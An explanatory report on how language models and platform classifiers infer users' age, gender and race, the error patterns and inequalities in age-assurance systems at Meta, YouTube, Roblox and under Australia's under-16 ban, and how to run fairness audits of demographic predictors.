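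Much of the age difference probably comes from what people write about. All three models favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by authors aged 65 or over but 15% of those by authors under 25. After the researchers accounted for topic, length, tone and other measured features, the gap for Black authors remained statistically significant only for Claude. Refusing to guess an individual's race therefore does not make a model's other decisions neutral.

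### Models that look up the account

A language model with web access can look up a user's name, picture and posts. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, o3 and Llama-3-8B-Web the handles of X accounts and asked for each user's age, gender, social class and politics. All three models are now old, and stronger ones may perform differently.

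The researchers created 48 accounts for invented people. X suspended 21 of them, leaving 27 for the main analysis. With the prompt the researchers chose for comparison, GPT-4o and o3 both predicted gender with 93% accuracy. Llama's accuracy was 41%, worse than chance, and it labeled no accounts as female. Accuracy for age was lower, at 45% for GPT-4o and 31% for o3.

The high scores for gender are weak evidence of how well the models would classify atypical users, because the accounts were deliberately typical. GPT-4o had written the posts to match each assigned profile. The older conservative men, for example, posted about flags, grandchildren and bourbon on the porch. To guess correctly, the models mostly needed to associate the same kinds of writing with each group as GPT-4o did. The sample was also too small to establish differences between groups, and none of the experimental differences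 reached statistical significance.

The models predicted gender and politics about as accurately on suspended accounts, where only the name and picture were visible, as on other accounts. This is consistent with the heavy reliance on names described earlier, but with so few accounts, even a large difference could have gone undetected.

The second test used 1,384 real people who had shared their Twitter handles and reported their demographics in a 2018 survey. GPT-4o identified gender correctly for 78% of them and o3 for 79%. GPT-4o showed no notable difference in accuracy between men and women, but o3 was clearly better at recognising men. GPT-4o was significantly worse at predicting the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates. The researchers counted people who were "somewhat" liberal or conservative as moderates, so the conservative group included only people who called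 themselves strongly conservative.

The models' accuracy for age, 90% for o3 and 72% for GPT-4o, is hard to interpret because one of the four age groups covered everyone from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33. A model that always answered "25 to 64" might have been about as accurate.

Small changes in the prompt also shifted o3's accuracy in predicting gender for the same survey accounts, which ranged from 59% to 79% depending on the wording and on whether the researchers supplied a handle or a link. Differences between models or between studies may therefore come from the prompts.

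### Longer histories

If too little text were the main problem, models should do better with a person's whole history. Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, using private conversations instead of public posts. They collected complete ChatGPT histories and demographic survey answers from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which people stated their demographics, they asked Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, to guess each person's gender and age group. The table shows its recall.

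| Group | Users | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Ages 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Ages 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Ages 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Ages 45 and over | 59 | 0% |

These rates imply an overall accuracy of about 76% for gender, compared with a majority baseline of 66%, and about 52% for age, compared with 40%. The histories contained useful information, but the model was much more accurate for men and younger people. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for gender. For users whose gender the model eventually predicted correctly, it needed an average of 21% of the history for men and 37% for women.

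To understand the errors, Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses. The model often treated questions about programming, Linux or finance as signs of a man, and it labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It also placed older people who discussed current technology, such as 3D modelling software, in younger age groups. A word-based model makes the same kind of mistake when it labels a female programmer as a man. A model's explanation may not show what produced its answer, but the errors in this study fit the explanations.

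The histories came from ChatGPT users, many of whom used it for technical work, so the recall figures may not apply to social media users. Training may also have left the model with a poor understanding of these four countries. It inferred that about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerian users lived elsewhere, often in the United States or Britain, citing their fluent English or technical skill.

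Newer models do not always infer more about users from their conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested how well Kimi K2.6 predicted several user attributes and found that it beat the majority baseline only for gender and English proficiency.

Language models can also miss facts when a profile is long. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) used a language model to compile detailed reports from people's social media profiles. Of the 25 stated facts that the system failed to extract, 20 came from the longest profile, which had about 114,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The 14 participants gave the system's inferences an average rating of 4.73 out of 5, but 14 people are too few to compare errors between demographic groups, so the high ratings do not show that the system works equally well for everyone.

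A small experiment with much newer models suggests that untypical people remain difficult to classify. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) repeatedly asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to the students who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about ice hockey tickets. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

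| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer assigned to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

The best model handled these texts well, so an atypical style does not always lead to a wrong answer. But the three weakest models were highly confident while doing no better than chance. Five of the six models were no more accurate when they stated higher confidence, so keeping only their confident predictions would not have removed the errors. Telling the models that people may adapt their writing to their audience, as a student does for a teacher, raised one model's accuracy by 21 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the three weakest.

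Lee used only three texts and chose ones that run against common expectations, so the error rates do not measure how often models misjudge teenagers in general. The results do show that a multiple-choice test can make a model look much better at judging age than it is. When Lee removed the three options and asked for an age, Claude Fable 5 gave an acceptable estimate for the 17-year-old in only 26% of trials. Lee accepted an estimate if it was within three years of the true age or was a range that included it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 33%, and the three weakest models never succeeded.

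## Age prediction on social media platforms

Age predictors usually underestimate the ages of older people and overestimate those of young people. Human guessers also underestimated older users' ages, but a model can do so even with correct labels and complete data. When a person's age is uncertain, predicting an age close to the mean produces smaller errors on average.

### Why predictions move towards the average

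Suppose 100 users write so similarly that a model cannot tell them apart. Their average age is 41, and five of them are 60. A model that minimises squared errors will predict 41 for all of them, which is right on average but 19 years too low for the five 60-year-olds.

The size of this effect depends on how much the inputs reveal about age. Take a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, and suppose it is well calibrated, so that the people it predicts to be 45 are 45 on average. If its predictions have a correlation of r with true age (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), then

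average prediction for people of a given age = mean age + r² × (their age − mean age)

In an invented example, the mean age is 30 and r is 0.7, so r² is 0.49. The average prediction for 60-year-olds is 30 + 0.49 × 30, or about 45. For 16-year-olds it is 30 − 0.49 × 14, or about 23.

When predictions are calibrated, the slope of the line that relates average predictions to true ages equals r². This slope is the covariance of predictions and true ages divided by the variance of true ages, and calibration makes that covariance equal to the variance of the predictions.

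An analyst could stretch the predictions by dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by 0.49. The average prediction for 60-year-olds would then be 60, but the average actual age of people predicted to be 60 would be about 45. Stretching also magnifies the random errors. In this example it would double the average squared error, making the model slightly worse than one that guessed 30 for everyone.

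Weak signals therefore harm some groups more than others. If r were only 0.5 for one group with the same mean age, the average prediction for its 16-year-olds would be 26.5 instead of 23. A platform looking for minors would miss more of them in that group.

### From estimating an age to enforcing a limit

A platform that enforces an age limit of 16 or 18 needs to know whether a user is under that limit. A model's average error in years is a poor measure of how well it does this, because a two-year error can make it classify a 16-year-old as an adult but makes no difference for a 40-year-old.

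The table continues the invented example. It assumes that users' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years and that predictions for people of the same age follow a bell curve. The platform flags anyone whose predicted age is below a cut-off.

| Cut-off for predicted age | 16-year-olds flagged | 25-year-olds flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20% | 6% |
| 25 | 62% | 34% |

With a cut-off of 18, the platform misses four out of five 16-year-olds. A cut-off of 25 finds most of them but also flags a third of 25-year-olds. Platforms can instead train a classifier to estimate the probability that someone is a minor, rather than an exact age. They must still choose a threshold. People close to 18 remain the hardest to classify because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may be in the same class at school and follow the same accounts.

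Platforms assess users' ages in different ways. In *age inference*, a model estimates age from data already in an account, such as posts, contacts and viewing habits, without asking the user to do anything. In *facial age estimation*, software estimates age from a selfie or video that the user takes. Platforms often use inference to decide whom to check, then offer those users a face scan or an identity check. Testing the face scan therefore does not measure how well a platform selects the users who should be checked.

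### Meta's age models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, asks new users for their date of birth and uses a model to find people whose stated age seems wrong. *How Meta uses AI to better understand people's ages on our platforms* (2022) described an "adult classifier" that separates adults from teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its signals included when a person created their account and how they interacted with other profiles and content, since people of similar ages tend to interact with similar things. Meta was also testing models that estimated age from writing style.

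To test the classifier, reviewers read posts that Meta considered strong evidence of age, such as birthday posts, with identifying details removed. They labelled each post as coming from an adult or a teenager. A post that congratulates someone on turning 15 is better evidence than a stranger's impression of their writing. However, users whose friends never post such messages are harder to label, and may also have the least activity for the classifier to analyse. Meta said it made the test data representative of its users but did not explain how.

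Before using the classifier in a country, Meta tested its accuracy there, both overall and for different groups. The only group it named was new users, who have not yet interacted with much content. Each language needed fluent reviewers, and collecting enough labels could take years, so speakers of less common languages may have waited longer for a well-tested model.

In May 2026, Meta announced that it was adding visual analysis to its search for children under 13, who are not allowed to use Facebook or Instagram. According to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), the system searches profiles for clues such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades, and scans photographs and videos for signs of age. Meta deactivates accounts that it thinks belong to children under 13 and deletes them unless the owner proves their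 age. Visual analysis was available only in some countries at first.

Meta has changed its description of the visual signs its system uses. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) reported in May that they included height and bone structure, and Meta gave the same examples in a June post about its services in India. On July 31, the company corrected its May post to say that the system does not use biometric data and recognises "general visual patterns" that suggest a child is in the picture. Whatever patterns it uses, the system could plausibly mistake a short adult, or one with a youthful face, for a child. The person in the picture may also not be the account holder, a problem that affected older studies of profile photographs too.

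A separate system looks for teenagers who gave an adult date of birth and moves them to Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact them and what they see. By May 2026, Meta was using it on Instagram in the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain, and had moved millions of accounts. It then extended the system to Instagram in the European Union and Brazil and to Facebook in the United States. EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026) reports that in November Meta announced a worldwide expansion on Instagram, which it expected to reach millions more teenagers. Newzroom dot Africa's *Meta uses AI to place millions of teens in age-appropriate Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that Facebook and later Threads will follow.

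Meta gives no error rate for any demographic group in these posts. The 2022 post describes tests on different groups but omits the results, and the 2026 posts do not include even an overall error rate. eWeek noted in May that Meta had not published how often the system misses children or wrongly flags adults, or any figures for people close to 13, 16 or 18. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the system is more likely to misclassify, for example, Black adults than White adults.

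### Accuracy limits in the American settlement

Meta will soon have to meet numerical limits on some age-prediction errors. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that a federal judge entered a consent judgment on August 26, 2026, settling claims by 52 state and territorial attorneys general. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reproduces the main terms in its critique of the settlement (EFF, 2026). The terms cap the share of minors that Meta's methods may wrongly classify as adults, not counting users who trick the check.

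| Age of the minors | Licensed methods, after one year | Meta's own methods, after one year | Meta's own methods, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 13–15 | 3% | 7% | 5% |

The limits are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who are harder to distinguish from adults. The quoted limits vary by age but not by race or gender, so a method could meet them and still have very unequal error rates across racial or gender groups. Suppose 80% of 16- and 17-year-old users belong to group A and 20% to group B. If a method misses 7% of group A and 22% of group B, it misses 10% overall and meets the limit.

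EFF also points out that the settlement sets no limit on the share of adults wrongly classified as minors. Meta must give those adults a clear way to appeal and must decide their appeals promptly. But because the settlement caps only missed minors, the simplest way for Meta to meet the cap is to flag more people, including more adults.

### YouTube and Roblox

YouTube also infers age from behaviour. In 2025, its owner, Google, began using AI to distinguish adults from minors by their viewing histories, according to the Associated Press report *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Viewing history is available even for people who never post, but several people may share an account. A parent who plays cartoons for small children could have a history that suggests a much younger viewer.

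Behaviour on other platforms can be just as misleading. Ortutay reports that the clues to a user's age on Instagram include posts about school, the ages of the user's friends and when the user logs in. Someone who is offline during school hours is more likely to be a pupil, but teachers are also offline then and also post about school.

The gaming platform Roblox allows children under 13 to join, but anyone who wants to chat must take a video selfie so that software can estimate their age from their face. Roblox told reporters that it deletes the videos after the check. Its chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, said in 2025 that the system could estimate the age of people between about 5 and 25 to within one or two years.

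That would be much more accurate than guesses from tweets, which were off by five to seven years on average in the experiments described earlier. It could still be too imprecise near an age limit, since a 15-year-old whose estimate is one and a half years too high would pass as 16. Kaufman's statement, as Ortutay reports it, also does not distinguish between groups, and some experts have questioned how reliable face scans are for women and some racial and ethnic groups.

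### Face scans in the Australian trial

Australia commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial, a test of age-checking technology, before it banned children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. The government published the results on September 1, 2025. Dawn's *Australian report raises concerns over age-verification software ahead of teen social ban* (2025), a Reuters story, quotes the trial's main findings on face scans.

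The scans were highly accurate for people over 19. Estimates were less certain for people in the trial's "grey zone", within three years of the limit. A 16-year-old, who is old enough to have an account, had an 8.5% chance of being estimated as under 16. At that rate, a platform that scanned 100,000 16-year-olds would wrongly reject 8,500 of them and need another way to check their age.

The trial also found that some systems were less accurate for older adults, non-Caucasian users and "female-presenting individuals near policy thresholds". The story gives no error rates for these groups. The lower accuracy may matter little for older adults, since a 70-year-old whose estimate is 15 years too low still passes easily, but it could matter much more for a 16-year-old girl.

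eWeek cites a 2024 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which accuracy also varied with age, sex, country of birth and image quality. No single algorithm was clearly best. The test is now old, but it gives platforms a reason to check each product on their own users.

### What happened after the ban

The ban took effect on December 10, 2025. It requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep children under 16 from having accounts, and the maximum penalty was initially A$49.5 million. The regulator, eSafety, said in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by early March. These figures count accounts, and one child may have had several.

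Many children still had accounts after the ban. eSafety surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 in January and February 2026. The share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% before the ban to 31.3% afterwards. About seven in ten children who had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had their account on that platform. The most common explanation, given by 66.8% of parents whose child had kept an account, was that the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age.

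Some platforms were not using age inference to enforce the ban, even when they already had suitable models. Others used very few signals or took months to identify a likely child with high confidence. The delay is partly due to new accounts containing almost no behaviour to analyse. A child can use the account freely while the platform gathers evidence.

Platforms also used face scans in ways that made errors more likely. At least one invited users who had said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered the wrong birth date. As a result, many 14- and 15-year-olds were likely to try a face scan, which is least reliable at those ages. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although providers generally recommend no more than five.

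Children can get past even a fairly accurate facial age scan by trying repeatedly. If a 15-year-old had a 20% chance of passing each scan and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. Scans of the same face usually give similar results, so the real increase would be smaller. But a platform that accepts the first favourable result will still pass more children than it would with a single scan.

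eSafety received some complaints from people aged 16 or over who had lost access, but wrongful blocking did not appear to be widespread on any platform. This is reassuring about how platforms enforced the ban in its first three months. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of their models, because a platform that checks few people will wrongly block few people. Stricter enforcement could produce more of these errors.

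### The test of 50 accounts

In July 2026, KJR Labs, which had also run tests for the 2025 trial, tested what happens before any face scan by opening 50 accounts with a stated age of 16. According to Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring Big Social in line*, which relays a Reuters report, no platform asked for proof of age for any of these accounts. All ten platforms covered by the ban rejected users who said they were under 16, but only the streaming service Kick refused to create an account without proof.

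Fifty accounts are enough to show that requests for proof were rare under the conditions of the test. If each account had independently had a 6% chance of triggering a request, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 5%. But the test does not measure how many real children the platforms miss, because that depends on what children do with their accounts. An inference model has no basis for flagging an account that shows no signs of belonging to a child.

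A Meta spokesperson similarly said that the test seemed inconsistent with guidance from the regulator, eSafety, under which platforms move to formal verification when behaviour suggests a user is underage or when someone reports the account. The guidance does allow platforms to rely on inference after sign-up, but only if the model flags likely children within a reasonable time. In response to the test, an eSafety spokesperson said that platforms had the technology and resources to comply. Australia had recently doubled its penalties for platforms that do not comply, according to Biometric Update.

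The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents age-check companies, said the test showed age assurance "has barely been tried". Its members would benefit from stricter requirements, but the test supports the narrower point that face scans cannot stop children who are never asked to take one. The association wants regulators to measure accuracy and set minimum standards.

### How errors multiply on appeal

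Platforms often let adults correct a wrong prediction by taking a face scan or showing identification. Meta, for example, requires an ID or a face scan by the company Yoti when it suspects that someone is changing their birthday from under 18 to over 18 to avoid its protections. These checks correct many errors, but if each check is less accurate for the same group, the inequality grows at every stage.

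In the invented example below, a platform has 450,000 adults in each of two groups. Its inference model wrongly flags 1% of group A and 3% of group B. The face scan wrongly rejects 5% of the flagged adults in group A and 15% of those in group B. Of the people it rejects, 4% in group A and 12% in group B have no accepted ID.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 450,000 | 450,000 | Equal |
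| Wrongly flagged | 4,500 | 13,500 | 3 times as many |
| Rejected by the face scan | 225 | 2,025 | 9 times as many |
| Without an accepted ID | 9 | 243 | 27 times as many |

Appeals lift the restrictions on all but 252 of the 18,000 flagged adults, but almost all of those 252 belong to group B. A platform would make the process look very successful if it reported only the total number of unresolved errors, and would understate the inequality if it reported only the first stage.

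The calculation assumes that every flagged adult appeals. Some will not notice the option, and others will not want to give a technology company a picture of their face or passport. These adults stay restricted even though they might have passed the age check. Meta acknowledged in 2022 that many people, especially young ones, have no government ID and that some who have one don't want to upload it.

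Face scans may also do worse on adults whom a model has flagged as minors than on adults in general. An 18-year-old is more likely than a 50-year-old both to behave like a minor online and to look like one. A company that tests its face scan on adults of all ages could therefore underestimate how often appeals fail. It would need to test the scan on flagged adults who appeal.

Limiting repeated attempts makes it harder for children to pass by chance, but it also stops adults from correcting a wrong result. If a scan wrongly rejects 15% of adults in group B and attempts are independent, a second try reduces the share rejected to about 2%. When a platform still suspects that a user is too young, eSafety recommends using a different method for the second check, such as a bank-based or ID check. This avoids repeating the same error but is harder for people without the necessary documents.

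### Restricting adults and missing children

The number of adults a platform should be willing to restrict depends partly on how many minors it finds. Suppose the platform in the example also has 100,000 minors who claim to be adults, and its model flags 80% of them. The model then flags 80,000 minors and 18,000 adults, and misses 20,000 minors. If there were only 10,000 such minors, the same model would flag 8,000 of them and still 18,000 adults, so most of the people the platform restricted would be adults.

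The choice also depends on how harmful each error is. If the platform has a calibrated probability that a user is a minor, it minimises total harm by flagging users whose probability is above

harm of flagging an adult ÷ (harm of flagging an adult + harm of missing a minor)

If missing a minor is four times as harmful as wrongly flagging an adult, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can treat adults unequally under this rule. Suppose 25% of new accounts in an area belong to minors. A new account with no activity gets a 25% probability of belonging to a minor, so the platform flags every adult who has just joined. An adult with years of posts about work and children may get a probability close to zero. The rule therefore flags adults with little online history more often than other adults, whatever their age.

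The harm of a wrong flag varies by country and platform. In Australia, a 16-year-old can lose an account the law allows them to have. Under the American settlement, the restrictions on teenagers' accounts include a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., apart from messages. EFF argues that the content rules could also block information about sexual health and abortion. Teenagers can loosen the restrictions by linking their account to a parent's, but this option is of little use to an adult misclassified as a teenager.

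Mistaking adults for teenagers could also put teenagers at risk. Meta does not let adults message teenagers who do not follow them, and an adult classified as a teenager might escape that rule. The company cited teenagers' safety as one reason it wanted to classify adults correctly.

A minor whom a platform mistakes for an adult keeps an adult's access to features and content, and strangers can contact them more easily. It is still unclear how much harm better age checks would prevent. eSafety saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving children under 16 in the first two months of 2026, compared with a year earlier. But so many children still use their accounts that the complaints do not show what an effective ban would do.

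In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, welcomed the American settlement's tools for families but objected to "invasive age assurance" for all users. EFF would rather give users of every age the same optional time limits and feed controls. Platforms could offer these without knowing anyone's age, but they would not protect a child who left them off.

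Meta argues that app stores should verify a user's age once and pass the result to every app. It now uses an age-range signal from Apple in Australia, one of the measures that eSafety had encouraged platforms to adopt. Google, which runs its own app store, objects that this approach does not cover desktop computers or devices that families share. Sharing also limits age inference, because a correct prediction of the account holder's age would still miss a child using a parent's account. eWeek cites earlier eSafety research in which 54% of Australian 8- to 12-year-olds on social media were using an account that belonged to a parent or carer.

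## How to audit a demographic predictor for unequal errors

A *fairness audit* compares a model's errors across groups of people whose attributes the auditor knows. It can reveal inequalities that a cap on total errors, like the one in Meta's American settlement, would miss. The auditor first states what the predictor is for, collects self-reported labels from the target population and chooses the groups to compare. The auditor then scores the predictor on each group, measures the uncertainty in those scores, looks for the causes of any differences and publishes the results.

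### Planning the test

The intended use determines which errors matter. A researcher who estimates the share of women among people posting about vaccines can tolerate mistakes that cancel out, but a platform that restricts accounts cannot. The use also determines which threshold to test. If a platform acts only on probabilities above 90%, a test at a 50% threshold doesn't measure the error rates its users face.

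The labels should come from a random sample of the target population, but many people won't reply, as Lockhart and colleagues found in their large survey of scholars. An auditor can check for some of the resulting skew by running the predictor on everyone invited. If it labels 30% of the invited users as over 50 but only 15% of the respondents, older users are probably underrepresented in the test.

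Auditors should choose which groups to compare before they see any errors. Otherwise they can pick whichever grouping gives the result they want, for example by reporting one error rate for all Asian users when a tool fails mainly on Chinese and Vietnamese women. They should also state in advance how large a gap in error rates would count as a problem.

### Two different comparisons

Calling a gender predictor biased can mean two things. It can mean that the predictor correctly identifies a smaller share of women than of men, which compares groups within the predicted attribute. Or it can mean that the predictor gets gender wrong more often for Black users than for White users, which compares groups within a different attribute, race.

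The table shows the share of users whose gender each of three invented predictors gets right. Each of the four groups has the same number of users.

| | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 95% | 75% | 95% | 75% |
| Predictor 2 | 95% | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| Predictor 3 | 95% | 75% | 75% | 95% |

All three predictors are 85% accurate overall. Predictor 1 is 20 percentage points less accurate for men than for women, but its accuracy doesn't differ by race. Predictor 2 is 20 points less accurate for Black users than for White users, but its accuracy doesn't differ by gender. Predictor 3 passes both comparisons, with 85% accuracy for women, men, Black users and White users, but it misgenders a quarter of White men and a quarter of Black women.

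*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) is named for this last problem, in which a model looks fair on each attribute separately but not on their combinations. It proves that searching for groups that a model treats unfairly is closely related to training a second model to predict the first model's decisions from people's protected attributes.

### Choosing the measures

To compare women with men, an auditor can use the difference in recall:

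recall gap = (women labelled as women ÷ all women) − (men labelled as men ÷ all men)

This gap is enough if the predictor has two categories and never abstains, because every man it misclassifies is labelled as a woman. Race predictors usually have more categories, so the auditor should also report which groups misclassified users are assigned to. Labelling most Black users as White distorts a study differently from spreading them across several groups.

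To compare the errors for Black and White users, the auditor needs two gaps, one for women and one for men:

recall gap = recall for Black women − recall for White women

false positive gap = share of Black men labelled as women − share of White men labelled as women

These are better than a difference in overall accuracy, which also depends on how many women and men each racial group contains.

If the predictor gives probabilities, the auditor can also compare calibration:

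calibration gap = share of women among Black users with a given probability − share of women among White users with the same probability

Suppose that among users to whom the predictor gives about a 70% probability of being women, 70% of the White users are women but only 55% of the Black users are. Anyone who relied on these probabilities would overestimate the number of Black women in the group. An auditor cannot use calibration to compare women with men, because all the women given a 70% probability are women.

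For predicted ages, the direction of the errors matters as well as their size:

average signed error = sum of (predicted age − true age) ÷ number of people

A positive average signed error means that the model's predictions are too high on average. The auditor should compare people of similar ages, because predictions tend towards the mean age. The invented age model in the previous section, with a mean age of 30 and an r² of 0.49, predicts about 5 years too high for 20-year-olds and 10 years too low for 50-year-olds. If 80% of group A are 20 and the rest are 50, the group's average signed error is about +2 years. If half of group B are 20 and half are 50, its average is about −2.5 years. The model's average error at each age is the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the groups' ages. For a platform with an age limit, the shares of minors missed and adults wrongly flagged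 matter more than the average signed errors.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated in two groups and still make very unequal errors. In an invented example, the predictor gives every user either an 80% or a 20% probability of being a woman, and labels those with 80% as women.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
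| Women | 500 | 320 |
| Users given 80% | 500, of whom 400 are women | 200, of whom 160 are women |
| Users given 20% | 500, of whom 100 are women | 800, of whom 160 are women |
| Recall for women | 80% | 50% |
| Men labelled as women | 20% | 6% |

The probabilities are accurate in both groups, but the predictor misses half the women in group B and a fifth of those in group A. It also misclassifies men in group A more than three times as often as men in group B.

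An analyst could raise recall in group B to 80% by labelling 480 more users as women, chosen at random from those with a 20% probability of being women. This would correctly label 96 more women but misgender 384 more men.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the conflict is general. Applied to gender, their three conditions are that the predicted probabilities of being a woman are calibrated within each group, that the average probability for women is the same in both groups, and that the average for men is too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. They also proved that coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The example fails the last two conditions, since the average for women is 68% in group A and 50% in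 group B, and the average for men is 32% in group A and 24% in group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no labels, using the equation

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

For group B, this gives (0.32/0.68) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.5, or about 6%. The first fraction depends on the base rate, so two groups with the same precision and recall but different base rates will have different false positive rates, unless the predictor makes no false positives.

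Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk much more often than White defendants, while others replied that its scores were calibrated. Both claims could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

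Calibration matters most when a researcher adds up probabilities to estimate how many women are in each group, while equal error rates matter more when a platform restricts individuals based on their predicted demographics.

If women make up nearly the same share of a platform's Black and White users, a large difference in recall between the two groups must have a cause other than base rates. For example, names may indicate gender less clearly in one group.

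### Users without a prediction

A predictor that can abstain has three possible outcomes for each user, and the audit result can depend on how the auditor treats the missing predictions. The table shows results for an invented gender predictor tested on 1,000 people from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 900 | 570 |
| Wrong label | 50 | 30 |
| No label | 50 | 400 |
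| Error rate, dropping people without a label | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Error rate, counting them as errors | 10% | 43% |
| Share of everyone given a wrong label | 5% | 3% |

Dropping the missing predictions makes the groups look almost equal, but counting them as errors makes the predictor look more than four times worse for group B. The last row favours group B.

Each figure suits a different purpose. A researcher who excludes unlabelled users would lose 40% of group B, so the second error rate shows a real problem. If the harm is misgendering, the last row is the right measure. An age-checking system may ask everyone without a prediction for identification, a smaller burden than blocking them. The auditor should therefore publish all three counts.

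*For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research* (2024), which tests name-based predictors, records these outcomes separately for women and men. It also reports the direction of the errors, which researchers commonly measure as

direction of errors = (men labelled as women − women labelled as men) ÷ everyone with a label

Comparing error counts can mislead when the groups differ in size. If a tool misgenders 45 of 900 men and 30 of 100 women, men appear worse off by count, but the error rate is 5% for men and 30% for women.

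### Uncertainty in small groups

An error rate from a few people says little about the rest of their group. A 95% confidence interval gives a range produced by a method that should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval works well for small groups. If a share p of n people have a wrong label, it is

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

Five errors among 20 people give an error rate of 25%, with an interval of about 11% to 47%. Fifty errors among 200 people give the same rate with a narrower interval, about 20% to 31%.

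The more familiar method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a predictor makes no errors on 20 people, this method gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the predictor never errs. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of language models and found that, with 100 questions, the familiar 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, did not solve the problem. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

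Several posts by the same person are not independent tests. Pagan and colleagues used an average of ten posts per author, so their 17 Asian authors contributed roughly 170 posts. An auditor who treated those posts as coming from 170 different people would make the interval too narrow.

The gap between groups also needs a confidence interval. If a predictor is wrong about 5 of 20 people in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another, the gap is 15 percentage points. A standard method that combines the two Wilson intervals gives a range of about 1 to 37 points. The predictor is probably worse for the smaller group, but the difference could be trivial or very large.

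Estimating a group's error rate of 25% to within about 5 points takes roughly 290 people from that group. If the group makes up 2% of users, a simple random sample would need about 14,500 people to include that many. It is much cheaper to recruit extra members of small groups and give them less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

### Combined groups and repeated tests

Combining attributes can leave very few people in each group, even in a large sample. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with nine ethnic backgrounds, twelve nationalities, three gender categories and three yes-or-no attributes. These make 2,592 groups, even without age. A test of 10,000 people would have an average of about four in each group.

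The same problem affects smaller studies with fewer categories. Yang and colleagues divide 263 users into six age groups, five racial groups and two genders, which makes 60 combinations and again leaves about four people in each. They nevertheless say that the sample supports a fair evaluation of intersectional groups.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) found only six Hispanic women over 80 in a medical dataset of 5,000 patients. They note that auditors often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for testing models, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes they combine. These limits are practical, but an auditor who uses them should list the excluded groups as untested.

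Herlihy and colleagues propose estimating results for small groups with a regression on everyone's data. The regression includes an effect for each attribute and each combination of attributes, and it penalizes large effects. A group with little data therefore gets an estimate close to one based on its separate attributes. On two datasets, from medicine and speech recognition, this method was considerably more accurate than scoring each group on its own.

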